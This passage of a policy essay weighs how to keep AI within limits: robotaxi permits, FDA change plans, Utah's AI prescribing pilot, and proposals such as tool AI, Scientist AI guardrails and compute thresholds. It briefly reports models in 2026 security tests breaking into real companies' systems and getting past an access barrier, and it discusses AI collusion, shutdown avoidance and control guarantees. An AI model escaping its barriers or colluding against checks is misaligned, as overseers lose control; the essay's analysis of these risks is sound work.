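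Under rules California approved in April 2026, a manufacturer must complete two phases of testing before it can deploy driverless cars, the first with a safety driver and the second without one. It must cover 50,000 miles in each phase and submit a structured argument that its cars are safe (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. By the $3/n$ rule, driving 50,000 miles without a failure only rules out failure rates above 60 per million miles. Human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles in the places where Waymo has collected most of its data, so a car could pass while crashing far more often than people do. Regulators therefore have to rely mostly on the written safety argument.

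Waymo now has much stronger evidence than that. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes data comparing their crashes with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
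| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

These figures imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo produced the comparison, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The remaining flaws in the data are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

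The evidence is weaker for newer areas. All 271.3 million miles come from five areas, whereas Waymo was operating in 15 by November. Even among the five, Atlanta contributed only 8.6 million miles. Waymo had no serious-injury crash there, which its data show as a reduction of 100%. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, we would expect

$$8.6 \times 0.22 \approx 1.9$$

such crashes, and the chance of seeing none would be $e^{-1.9}$, or about 15%. A perfect record in Atlanta is therefore quite possible even if the cars are no safer there than human drivers. For injuries of any kind the evidence is already strong, with about 7 crashes where human drivers would have had about 56. A company can find out fairly quickly whether its cars cause more minor injuries in a new city, but it takes much longer to find out about deaths.

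The human figures also exclude freeways, where Waymo had trouble. In June it recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars had driven into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Waymo had paused its freeway rides in May and resumed them later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

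California removed freeways from Waymo's permit on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesperson who called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept driving into places where people were working. Waymo told Newsweek that there was no collision or injury on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in other states, where the DMV has no authority. By the end of November it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars for entering closed freeway lanes and for not staying stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

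In these incidents, the cars were still inside their permitted area. Software can enforce a geographical limit almost perfectly, because a computer can easily compare a car's position with a map. But a permanent map does not show that workers closed a lane an hour ago, so the car has to recognise cones, signs and gestures to stay out of it. Limits that depend on what is happening on the road are therefore only as reliable as the car's perception.

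Public officials can mark some of these conditions as areas on a map. Under a California law, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid, and a company whose cars ignore it may lose its permit, according to Sierra Daily News. A similar electronic notice could cover roadworks, but only if the crew sent it.

Tesla has also moved from a system that drivers could use almost anywhere to a taxi service with a defined area. In September 2026 it began commercial rides in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that Tesla plans to add more cars and places gradually. Removing the driver prevents the kind of misuse seen with Autopilot, but it also leaves no driver to correct the car's mistakes. A petition behind NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*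 (2026) alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast past schools when lower limits apply. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate further. If the allegation is right, this would be another limit that can't be enforced just by restricting which roads the cars use.

### Widening a medical system by rule

A medical device maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a major change to a device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This works well enough for a hip implant but is awkward for an AI model, which its maker may want to retrain every few months.

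In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes to medical devices in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the maker follows the plan, it can release the changes without another review, but they have to stay within the device's intended use.

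Suppose the FDA has approved a model that detects bleeding in brain scans. A plan could let the maker retrain it on images from a new scanner, as long as the new version still finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a test. The plan could not cover using the model to look for tumours, because that would be a new intended use and would need a new review.

Repeated testing can undermine such a plan. If a version that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and the maker tries 20 such versions on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is

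$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A sound plan therefore has to control how often the maker may try again, as well as setting the pass mark.

Utah has applied a similar approach to autonomy. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Physicians become less involved as the number of patients grows.

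| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The stages give the AI more independence but not more treatments to choose from. By the $3/n$ rule, 100 prescriptions without a mistake would rule out only error rates above 3%, and 500 would rule out those above 0.6%. That may be enough evidence for acne creams, where a bad choice usually causes sore skin or leaves the acne no better, but it would be far too little for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. How quickly to relax human review therefore depends heavily on how much harm the most dangerous drug on the list can do.

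Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. A renewal continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen, whereas Nolla's AI chooses the initial treatment. Each pilot has clear limits, but the state has moved from renewals to new prescriptions, and a successful acne pilot would be an obvious argument for a longer list. Several deliberate approvals can still widen a system's domain considerably, but they have the advantage that someone has to make each decision and can ask for evidence first.

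### Connecting a general model to a machine

A new connection can let a system do more even if the model stays the same. In the 2026 cybersecurity tests, an open internet connection was enough for models to break into real companies' systems. Similar connections now let general models act in the physical world.

A conventional factory robot repeats programmed movements, and engineers must reprogram it for each new job. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a more flexible model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The job was narrow and the setting controlled. A 4% failure rate is tolerable if the robot drops a part, but much less so if it hits a worker.

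Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, went further in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), which tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. The result also comes from a simulation, which contains only the effects that someone thought to include, as Layzell's circuits showed.

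The test suggests that general models are also becoming able to control robots, although a robot that fails four times in ten isn't ready for a factory, let alone a home. A company may soon be able to use a chatbot to control a machine by writing some connecting software. If it does, earlier tests of the chatbot's answers will be poor evidence of how safely it controls the machine.

Engineers can still limit the machine itself. Weak motors, a speed cap and a stop button that cuts the power work the same way whichever model is in control. They are also easier to test than the model because each has only one function. But these limits don't check whether an action is sensible, so a slow, weak robot can still give someone the wrong pills.

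### Replacing a narrow model with a general one

A service can keep its name and purpose while the technology behind it changes completely. A police force that once used a purpose-built tool to score the risk of reoffending might instead ask a language model to write an assessment. Sam Relins and Daniel Birks of the University of Leeds argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that the usual safety checks depend on features of narrow tools that general models don't have.

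| What people check | Why this worked for a narrow tool | The problem with a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Developers defined the right answers in advance and could count errors | Free text often has no agreed standard of correctness |
| Bias | They could compare error rates between groups | Bias may lie in the wording, such as "aggressive" for one group and "distressed" for another |
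| Explanation | They could change each input and see how the score moved | The model writes a convincing explanation that may not reflect how it reached its answer |
| Accountability | The tool gave a score and an officer made the decision | The model does the analysis that the officer used to do |

Much of this checking was part of building the tool. Developers had to decide what counted as a correct prediction and collect examples before they could train a model to predict reoffending. Because many forces used tools for the same task, researchers could also apply what they learned from one force to another. Narrow tools were slow and expensive to build, so there were few enough for auditors to keep up, whereas a general model can be put to a new use with just a new prompt.

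The usual reply is that an officer will review whatever the model writes. Relins and Birks consider this incoherent for tasks such as summarising a case file, because the reviewer can't find the errors without reading the file, which is the work the model was meant to save. Suppose checking a summary properly takes as long as writing one, and officers check a fraction $f$ of the summaries. Compared with writing them all, the force saves a fraction $1-f$ of the time and catches at most a fraction $f$ of the errors. If officers check one summary in five, the force saves 80% of the time and misses at least 80% of the errors.

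Checking isn't always that slow. A model could link each statement to a page in the file so that an officer could check it. This would expose invented facts but would do little to reveal important facts the model left out. Sampling is also more useful than the calculation implies, because it can reveal how often a system makes mistakes even though it doesn't catch most of them. Utah's weekly checks can work this way, but a physician can judge one choice from a short list of creams far more easily than an officer can judge a long summary.

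Relins and Birks recommend that police forces use a narrow tool wherever one is feasible, and pause operational use of general models until researchers have developed tests for specific police tasks. They want rules to treat any tool built on a general model as general, as Bengio's definition does. The same would apply to any process that uses a general model for even one step. For example, a force might keep its old risk-scoring tool but start using a language model to extract the tool's inputs from officers' notes. The score would look the same, but the tool's known error rate would no longer apply.

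Their case is conceptual, supported by other people's studies of language models, and includes no trial of a police system. They also acknowledge that narrow policing tools have a poor record. Bias in face recognition and in predictions of reoffending is well documented, but being able to measure a fault doesn't mean that anyone will fix it.

The argument is also too sweeping about accuracy. If a force asks a general model only whether a report mentions a weapon, it can measure the model's error rate by comparing its answers with people's labels for 1,000 reports. Relins and Birks would still call this a general system, with some reason, because the supplier may replace the model with a version that makes different mistakes. But the force could repeat the test for each version. A general model with a fixed question and a fixed set of answers is much easier to check than one that writes assessments,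 so rules that treat the two alike would discourage forces from choosing the safer option.

### What kept systems within their limits?

Technical enforcement was the most reliable safeguard where a computer could check the limit. A robotaxi's service area is a set of coordinates and Nolla's AI has a list of treatments, so neither limit depends on users reading the instructions. Enforcement worked less well where the system itself had to recognise the limit, as with closed lanes. Autopilot's attention checks failed because drivers could pass them without paying attention.

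California used its permit system to take Waymo off freeways after the company's software failed to keep cars out of a closure on Highway 101. The state removed freeways from the permit six days after that incident, though nearly six months after similar incidents in May. NHTSA took more than two years from opening its Autopilot investigation to obtaining a recall, and the recall still let drivers use the system on unsuitable roads. The main difference is the burden of proof. Waymo needs permission to drive on California's freeways and must show that it has fixed the problem before it returns. Tesla needed no permission for its customers to use Autopilot on a new kind of road, so the regulator had to gather evidence from hundreds of crashes to show that something was wrong.

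Regulators can act only on what they know. Companies with driverless cars have to report even minor collisions, so outsiders can check Waymo's record in some detail. But Tesla received automatic data mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. A police force that uses a language model for summaries may have even less information because, unlike a crash, a missing fact leaves no physical evidence.

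Liability did least to keep these systems within their limits, partly because it works slowly. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash that involved Autopilot. The prospect of such verdicts gives companies a reason to restrict their products, but Tesla had been selling cars with Autopilot for a decade by the time of this one. Makers of Level 2 systems can also avoid liability more easily than driverless taxi companies, because they can blame a crash on the human who is nominally in charge.

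All four safeguards work only if someone has defined what the system is for. Driving permits and medical approvals do this, but a general model usually comes without a defined domain, so the organisation that adopts it has to set the limits and find a way to enforce them.

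## What should be limited: breadth, autonomy or something else?

It is hard to train a powerful system to be narrow, and even a narrow biological tool can help someone make a weapon. Researchers who want powerful AI to stay under human control have therefore proposed limiting things other than breadth, such as a system's freedom to act, its goals, or where organisations use it.

### Leaving the action to people

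In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He agreed that an AGI acting as an agent would be dangerous but saw no need to build one, according to LessWrong's *Tool AI*. Developers could instead build "tool AI", which gives people information and leaves them to act on it. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route but doesn't drive the car.

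Yudkowsky replied a month later that tool AI raised similar problems of specification and safety. Google Maps is an easy case because its objective, a short journey, is simple and the driver can check the result. A tool that plans a cure for a disease also needs an objective, which may leave out something people care about. In the earlier example, a system could choose option D, which scored 20 but was worth −50. A tool with the same objective would only recommend D, and its user could refuse. This is an advantage over an agent only if the user sees what is wrong with D. A driver may notice that a route crosses a closed bridge, but few people could find the flaw in a thousand-page plan for a new drug.

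The essayist Gwern Branwen raised a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that even if tools are safer, agents will displace them because agents work better.

One reason to give an AI autonomy is speed. If a job takes 500 steps and an AI needs two seconds for each, an agent finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends one minute approving each step, the job takes more than eight and a half hours, and the company has to pay that person. The other reason is that acting helps a system learn and answer questions. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and when to look something up, whereas a pure tool has to work with whatever its user supplies.

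The market has largely moved as Gwern predicted. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (November 2026) advertised models cheap enough to "run agents 24-7 doing real engineering work". But competition alone doesn't determine how much autonomy an AI gets when its actions need permission. Utah's AI prescribers, however fast, could not start work until the state approved them. Few such rules cover programming or office work, where companies most want agents.

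### General knowledge without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues go further than Karnofsky and propose an AI with no goals. They call it Scientist AI because it would be designed to understand the world rather than change it.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars". Affordances are the actions available to a system, goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, and intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge. A chess program has a goal, since it prefers winning to losing, but it has few affordances. They argue that a system needs all three to pose a serious risk of loss of control. Their proposed Scientist AI would have wide knowledge but no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

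It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The paper describes the calculation in words, which amount to

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D), \qquad P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D \mid T).$$

Here $X$ is a question, $Y$ a possible answer, $D$ the data and $T$ a theory. $\ell(T)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the theory, so each extra bit halves the theory's initial weight, as in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The system averages the predictions of all the theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data.

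Suppose two theories about a new drug fit the data equally well. One takes 20 bits to state and predicts that the drug is safe, while the other takes 23 bits and predicts serious harm. The simpler theory gets eight times the weight, so the estimated probability of harm is one in nine, or about 11%. A system that relied only on the simpler theory would put it at zero. This is why Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action if the estimated chance of harm exceeds a set limit.

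In principle, each question has only one correct probability, so the system would have no freedom to choose an answer based on its effects. But a prediction can still influence events. A forecast that one candidate will win an election might change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking what would happen if the AI did not exist or could not affect anything.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the most serious objection, which is that someone could easily turn Scientist AI into an agent. A user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have a simple program carry out each answer, and feed the results into the next question. A user could also ask for help with a biological weapon without turning the system into an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers, but they accept that technical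 measures aren't enough without laws and international agreements. Screening also doesn't prevent misuse of a stolen copy that is run without it.

It is also uncertain whether anyone can build the full system. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories about particular subjects, using networks much smaller than the leading models. A real inference machine would only approximate the correct probabilities, though Bengio and colleagues expect its accuracy to improve with more computing power. As a first step, they plan to fine-tune an existing model into a guardrail.

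They also see a place for narrow agents. Developers could confine an agent's knowledge and actions to one domain, such as driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot, and have Scientist AI check what it proposes. Bengio and colleagues think people might operate such agents safely if these limits made the risk of losing control small enough, though some risk would remain. They add that narrow AIs could collude with one another, which is a concern for any plan to replace one general system with many specialised ones.

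### Can narrow services add up to an agent?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected general ability to come from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, a model he calls comprehensive AI services. One service might translate documents and another design circuits. Others would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do almost anything without a single general agent in charge. The model limits each service's task rather than its knowledge, because knowing a lot about the world can make a translator better without expanding its task.

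One worry is that the services, once joined, would behave like one general agent. Drexler replies that a group of rational agents need not pursue any single objective. A standard example from voting theory shows why. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C.

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three services prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group therefore has no consistent goal, even though each service does, because no scoring rule could put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

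However, this depends on how the services make decisions together. Suppose a company gives one planning service an open-ended goal, such as increasing profit, and has the others carry out its instructions. One writes code, another sends emails and a third makes payments. The whole system then pursues the planner's goal using the services' combined abilities, and it has the same reason as Russell's coffee robot to avoid being switched off. Many language-model agents already work roughly like this, with a general model calling specialised programs.

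Harm doesn't require a shared goal either. The trading programs in the Flash Crash had no common objective, but their reactions to one another made prices fall faster. Drexler acknowledges that AI services would bring many risks, including the risk that they could help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build. Researchers would also need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging.

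Drexler is more optimistic because he considers collusion fragile and easy to disrupt. Suppose ten AI systems check a dangerous plan, and each has a 90% chance of approving it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten approve it is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and a single refusal is enough to alert people. But if all ten are copies of one model that respond in the same way, the chance is still 90%. A company that relies on AI checkers should therefore use models from different developers, though even those may share weaknesses if they learned from similar data.

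### Forbidding a combination

Aguirre and the physicist Max Tegmark would forbid AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre says the safest systems have at most one of these properties to a high degree. Examples include a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. Systems with two would also be allowed but would need careful management. For example, a very capable general system could answer questions as long as it did not act by itself.

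Aguirre uses the term "tool AI" for everything short of the forbidden combination. This category is wider than Karnofsky's because it includes some autonomous systems. It also includes composite systems made from AI models and ordinary software, which could be very general and very capable even if no component were close to AGI. Like Drexler's services, such a system might become a general agent if someone automated the steps that people were supposed to control. Aguirre proposes that people make the important decisions and that any autonomous part have guaranteed limits on what it can do.

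Critics of tool AI objected to Tegmark in 2024 that a tool might still develop instrumental goals, and that people could do great harm with a tool they fully controlled. Tegmark replied that his definition already required tools to be controllable. A company would have to give a quantitative guarantee of control before releasing its system, just as a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe. For tools that are controllable but dangerous, Tegmark pointed to the existing restrictions on who may use plastic explosives.

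One critic answered that "tool AI" then meant little more than safe AI, whether or not it was an agent. Another pointed out that a harmless assistant could write the code for a dangerous agent if someone asked. Tegmark agreed that safety standards would presumably have to ban completely unrestricted assistants, while allowing more limited ones. The first criticism is right about the term, but Tegmark's proposal still has substance because it moves the burden of proof to the developer, as California's driving permits do.

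The guarantee is hard to provide. Aguirre wants a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. By the $3/n$ rule, showing through tests alone that a system escapes control less than once in a million uses would take three million tests without an escape, all drawn from the conditions of real use. Nobody knows those conditions for a general system. Aguirre therefore hopes for mathematical proofs that a program has certain properties, such as always obeying a shutdown command. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and AI that is good at mathematics should make longer proofs practical. But a proof covers only what programmers manage to define. They might prove that a program stops when it receives a certain signal, but not that it will never talk the operator out of sending one.

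Developers have also moved closer to the combination that Aguirre wanted to prevent. The models in Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity incidents worked for many hours without supervision and were skilled enough to break into real organisations. It is hard to say whether they crossed the threshold, because neither Aguirre's three circles nor Tegmark's definition includes a scale.

### What has Microsoft built?

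Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made the most prominent corporate case for limiting breadth. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) announced a new research team to build extremely capable systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. He argued that a series of specialised superintelligences would be easier to contain and align than a single unlimited one. In an essay on interest.co.nz, he wrote more firmly that developers must focus on domain-specific superintelligence.

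In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) also described the launch as an attempt to catch up in the race to build AGI.

Suleyman's own examples were not all narrow. One was an AI companion that would help people learn, work and organise their lives, which is a very broad task. The main narrow example was MAI-DxO, which diagnoses difficult medical cases. Suleyman reported that it solved 85% of a set of published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. But this narrow system worked by coordinating general-purpose language models, and it did best with OpenAI's o3.

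MAI-DxO also illustrates Gwern's second argument, because it chooses which tests to order as it works through a case. Suleyman reported that doctors needed many more expensive tests on the same cases. A system that could not choose its next test would have had less information.

Microsoft has since released both narrow and general models. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) announced seven models in June, most of them for specific tasks such as transcribing speech, generating voices or editing images. The flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, was a general reasoning model. According to its technical report (Microsoft AI, 2026), training on books, news, academic papers and code gave the underlying model "broad predictive competence and knowledge". *Microsoft Build 2026* (Microsoft AI, 2026) cites MAI-Thinking-1's 97% score on a mathematics competition as evidence of general-purpose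 reasoning.

Microsoft's base models have also become much larger. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft announced in October. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 80 billion active at a time. Suleyman told staff that it was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computing power to train.

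*Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Superintelligence team builds leading general models and then tunes them for particular industries. Customers can also tune the models on records of their own work. One version specialises in Excel, and Microsoft is developing another for healthcare with the Mayo Clinic. Fine-tuning makes the models more useful for these jobs, but it doesn't remove their other abilities. They may therefore not be as easy to contain as Suleyman expected narrow systems to be.

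Suleyman's description of the goal has changed too. In June 2026 he defined humanist superintelligence as AI that remains a tool under human control, without requiring it to be specialised. In 2025 he had already acknowledged the likely obstacle, that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster. He called this a collective action problem that companies and governments would have to solve together. Microsoft's record since then suggests that competition soon pushes a company that prefers narrow systems towards general ones, at least when general models are the best starting point for so many products.

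### Limiting where AI is used

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would put most of the limits outside the model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic new laws or technical breakthroughs. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society.

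Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a fraudulent email. A model asked to write a friendly message inviting a customer to open an attachment usually can't tell whether the user works in marketing or is trying to steal passwords. An email provider, however, can see who sent the message, how many people received it and what the attachment contains. They conclude that most defences against misuse should be in systems like the email provider's. For accidents, they favour familiar methods such as monitoring, audits and giving each system only the access it needs.

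This fits the evidence from driving, where permits and geographical limits have worked better than instructions. It also removes the need to decide whether a model is general. A hospital can restrict what an AI may do with patients' records, whatever other abilities the model has.

The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 are harder to fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's account, because they occurred during safety tests, before the developers had released some of the models. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting a model to a live network counts as deployment, even if only testers use it. Closing the connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI's models got past their barrier, so limits on access may fail if a model is good enough at finding their flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected society to have decades to adapt. Office work may well change that slowly, but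 a new model can be much better at breaking into computers than one released a few months earlier.

Each proposal therefore depends on a condition that its supporters can't fully control.

| Proposal | What it restricts | What it permits | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | Action | General knowledge and advice | Users can judge the advice and don't automate their approval |
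| Drexler's services | The task of each service | General ability across the collection | Nobody puts an open-ended planner in charge |
| Scientist AI | Goals and actions | General knowledge, reported as probabilities | Nobody builds an agent around it |
| Aguirre and Tegmark's ban | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Up to two of the three, with safeguards | Someone can measure all three |
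| Suleyman's 2025 proposal | Domain and autonomy | Superhuman skill in chosen fields | Competitors accept similar limits |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's approach | Access and use | Models of any breadth | The controls withstand the model's abilities |

To prevent loss of control, restricting a model's actions and autonomy looks more practical than restricting its knowledge. A developer can withhold a tool or require approval without understanding how the model's skills fit together, but making a general model narrow requires that understanding. For misuse, who has access matters more, because a tool that only answers questions can still give a skilled attacker the missing part of a plan.

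### Can a law define generality?

A law that treats general AI differently needs a test that companies and officials can apply. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't specify how many tasks are required or how different they have to be.

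The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) make the test more concrete. According to SCL's summary, *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

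A common approximation for the training compute of a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. The AI Act itself mentions one billion parameters as a sign of generality, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A model of that size would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach $10^{23}$ operations.

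The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without text on biological threats had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, which took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. They fall below the threshold even though they can write about many subjects. They would have exceeded the threshold of $10^{22}$ in the Commission's earlier draft, which Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares with the final version. The higher threshold exempts many small developers, and it may do little harm if models of that size are too weak to be dangerous.

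The two conditions are only indicative. The guidelines give examples of specialised models that don't count as general-purpose even if their training used more than $10^{23}$ operations, such as models that transcribe speech, increase the resolution of images, forecast the weather or play chess. Such a transcription model meets both conditions because it generates text, but it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Classifying a model therefore still requires judging how many different things it can do well.

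The Act places stricter duties on general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses this risk, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Models below that figure can qualify on other criteria, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

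The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Andrš (2026) writes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the rules may also cover models that a company never releases. That could matter more if developers start keeping their strongest models for internal use.

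Neither condition measures autonomy. A chatbot without tools and an agent that controls a computer get the same result if they run on the same model. This makes some sense, since a customer can easily turn the chatbot into an agent. But it means that a developer gains nothing under this test by offering only the safer form, which is what Karnofsky would have wanted developers to do.

### Which dangerous systems do the tests catch?

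The test for generality works worst for biological tools. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about $10^{24}$ operations to train, ten times the EU figure. But it generates proteins rather than language, images or video, so it doesn't meet the Commission's conditions. Bengio's broader definition, which counts a wide range of tasks within one science as generality, might well include it.

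The United States briefly had a rule for such models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, $10^{23}$, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a specialised model can be dangerous with far less computing power than a general one needs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

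| System | EU general-purpose test | 2023 US order | Ban on the three properties together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading language model, run as an agent | Caught | Caught above $10^{26}$ operations | Caught if all three are high enough |
| The same model without tools | Caught | Caught above $10^{26}$ operations | Missed, because its autonomy is low |
| Large protein model such as ESM3 | Missed | Caught | Missed, because it is narrow |
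| Small drug-design model | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Flight-control software like Boeing's | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Even the biological threshold would have missed a small drug-design model like the one Urbina and colleagues used to find toxic molecules. A developer might also have avoided that threshold by adding enough other data that biological sequences were no longer the main part of the training data. The order only required developers to report what they were doing and how they tested it. It didn't stop them from building or releasing a model.

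Any fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a model takes $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If another developer needs only a quarter as much compute, as Suleyman said Microsoft did, its equally capable model takes $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations and falls below the threshold. The Commission could still classify the second model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it would first have to find out about the model. Compute is still a convenient first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

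Newer American laws still focus on general models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but only if they were trained on broad data and designed for general use. The law would not cover a model trained only on virus sequences, however large.

The AI Act has a separate category for high-risk uses, and a model that helps diagnose patients or select job applicants may fall into it whether or not the model is general. The EU has postponed the duties for this category to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). These duties should eventually cover some of the narrow systems the generality test misses. But they depend on the purpose a provider declares, and a person looking for a new poison won't declare that purpose.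 A law that addresses that danger would have to consider what a model can design and who can get a copy of it.
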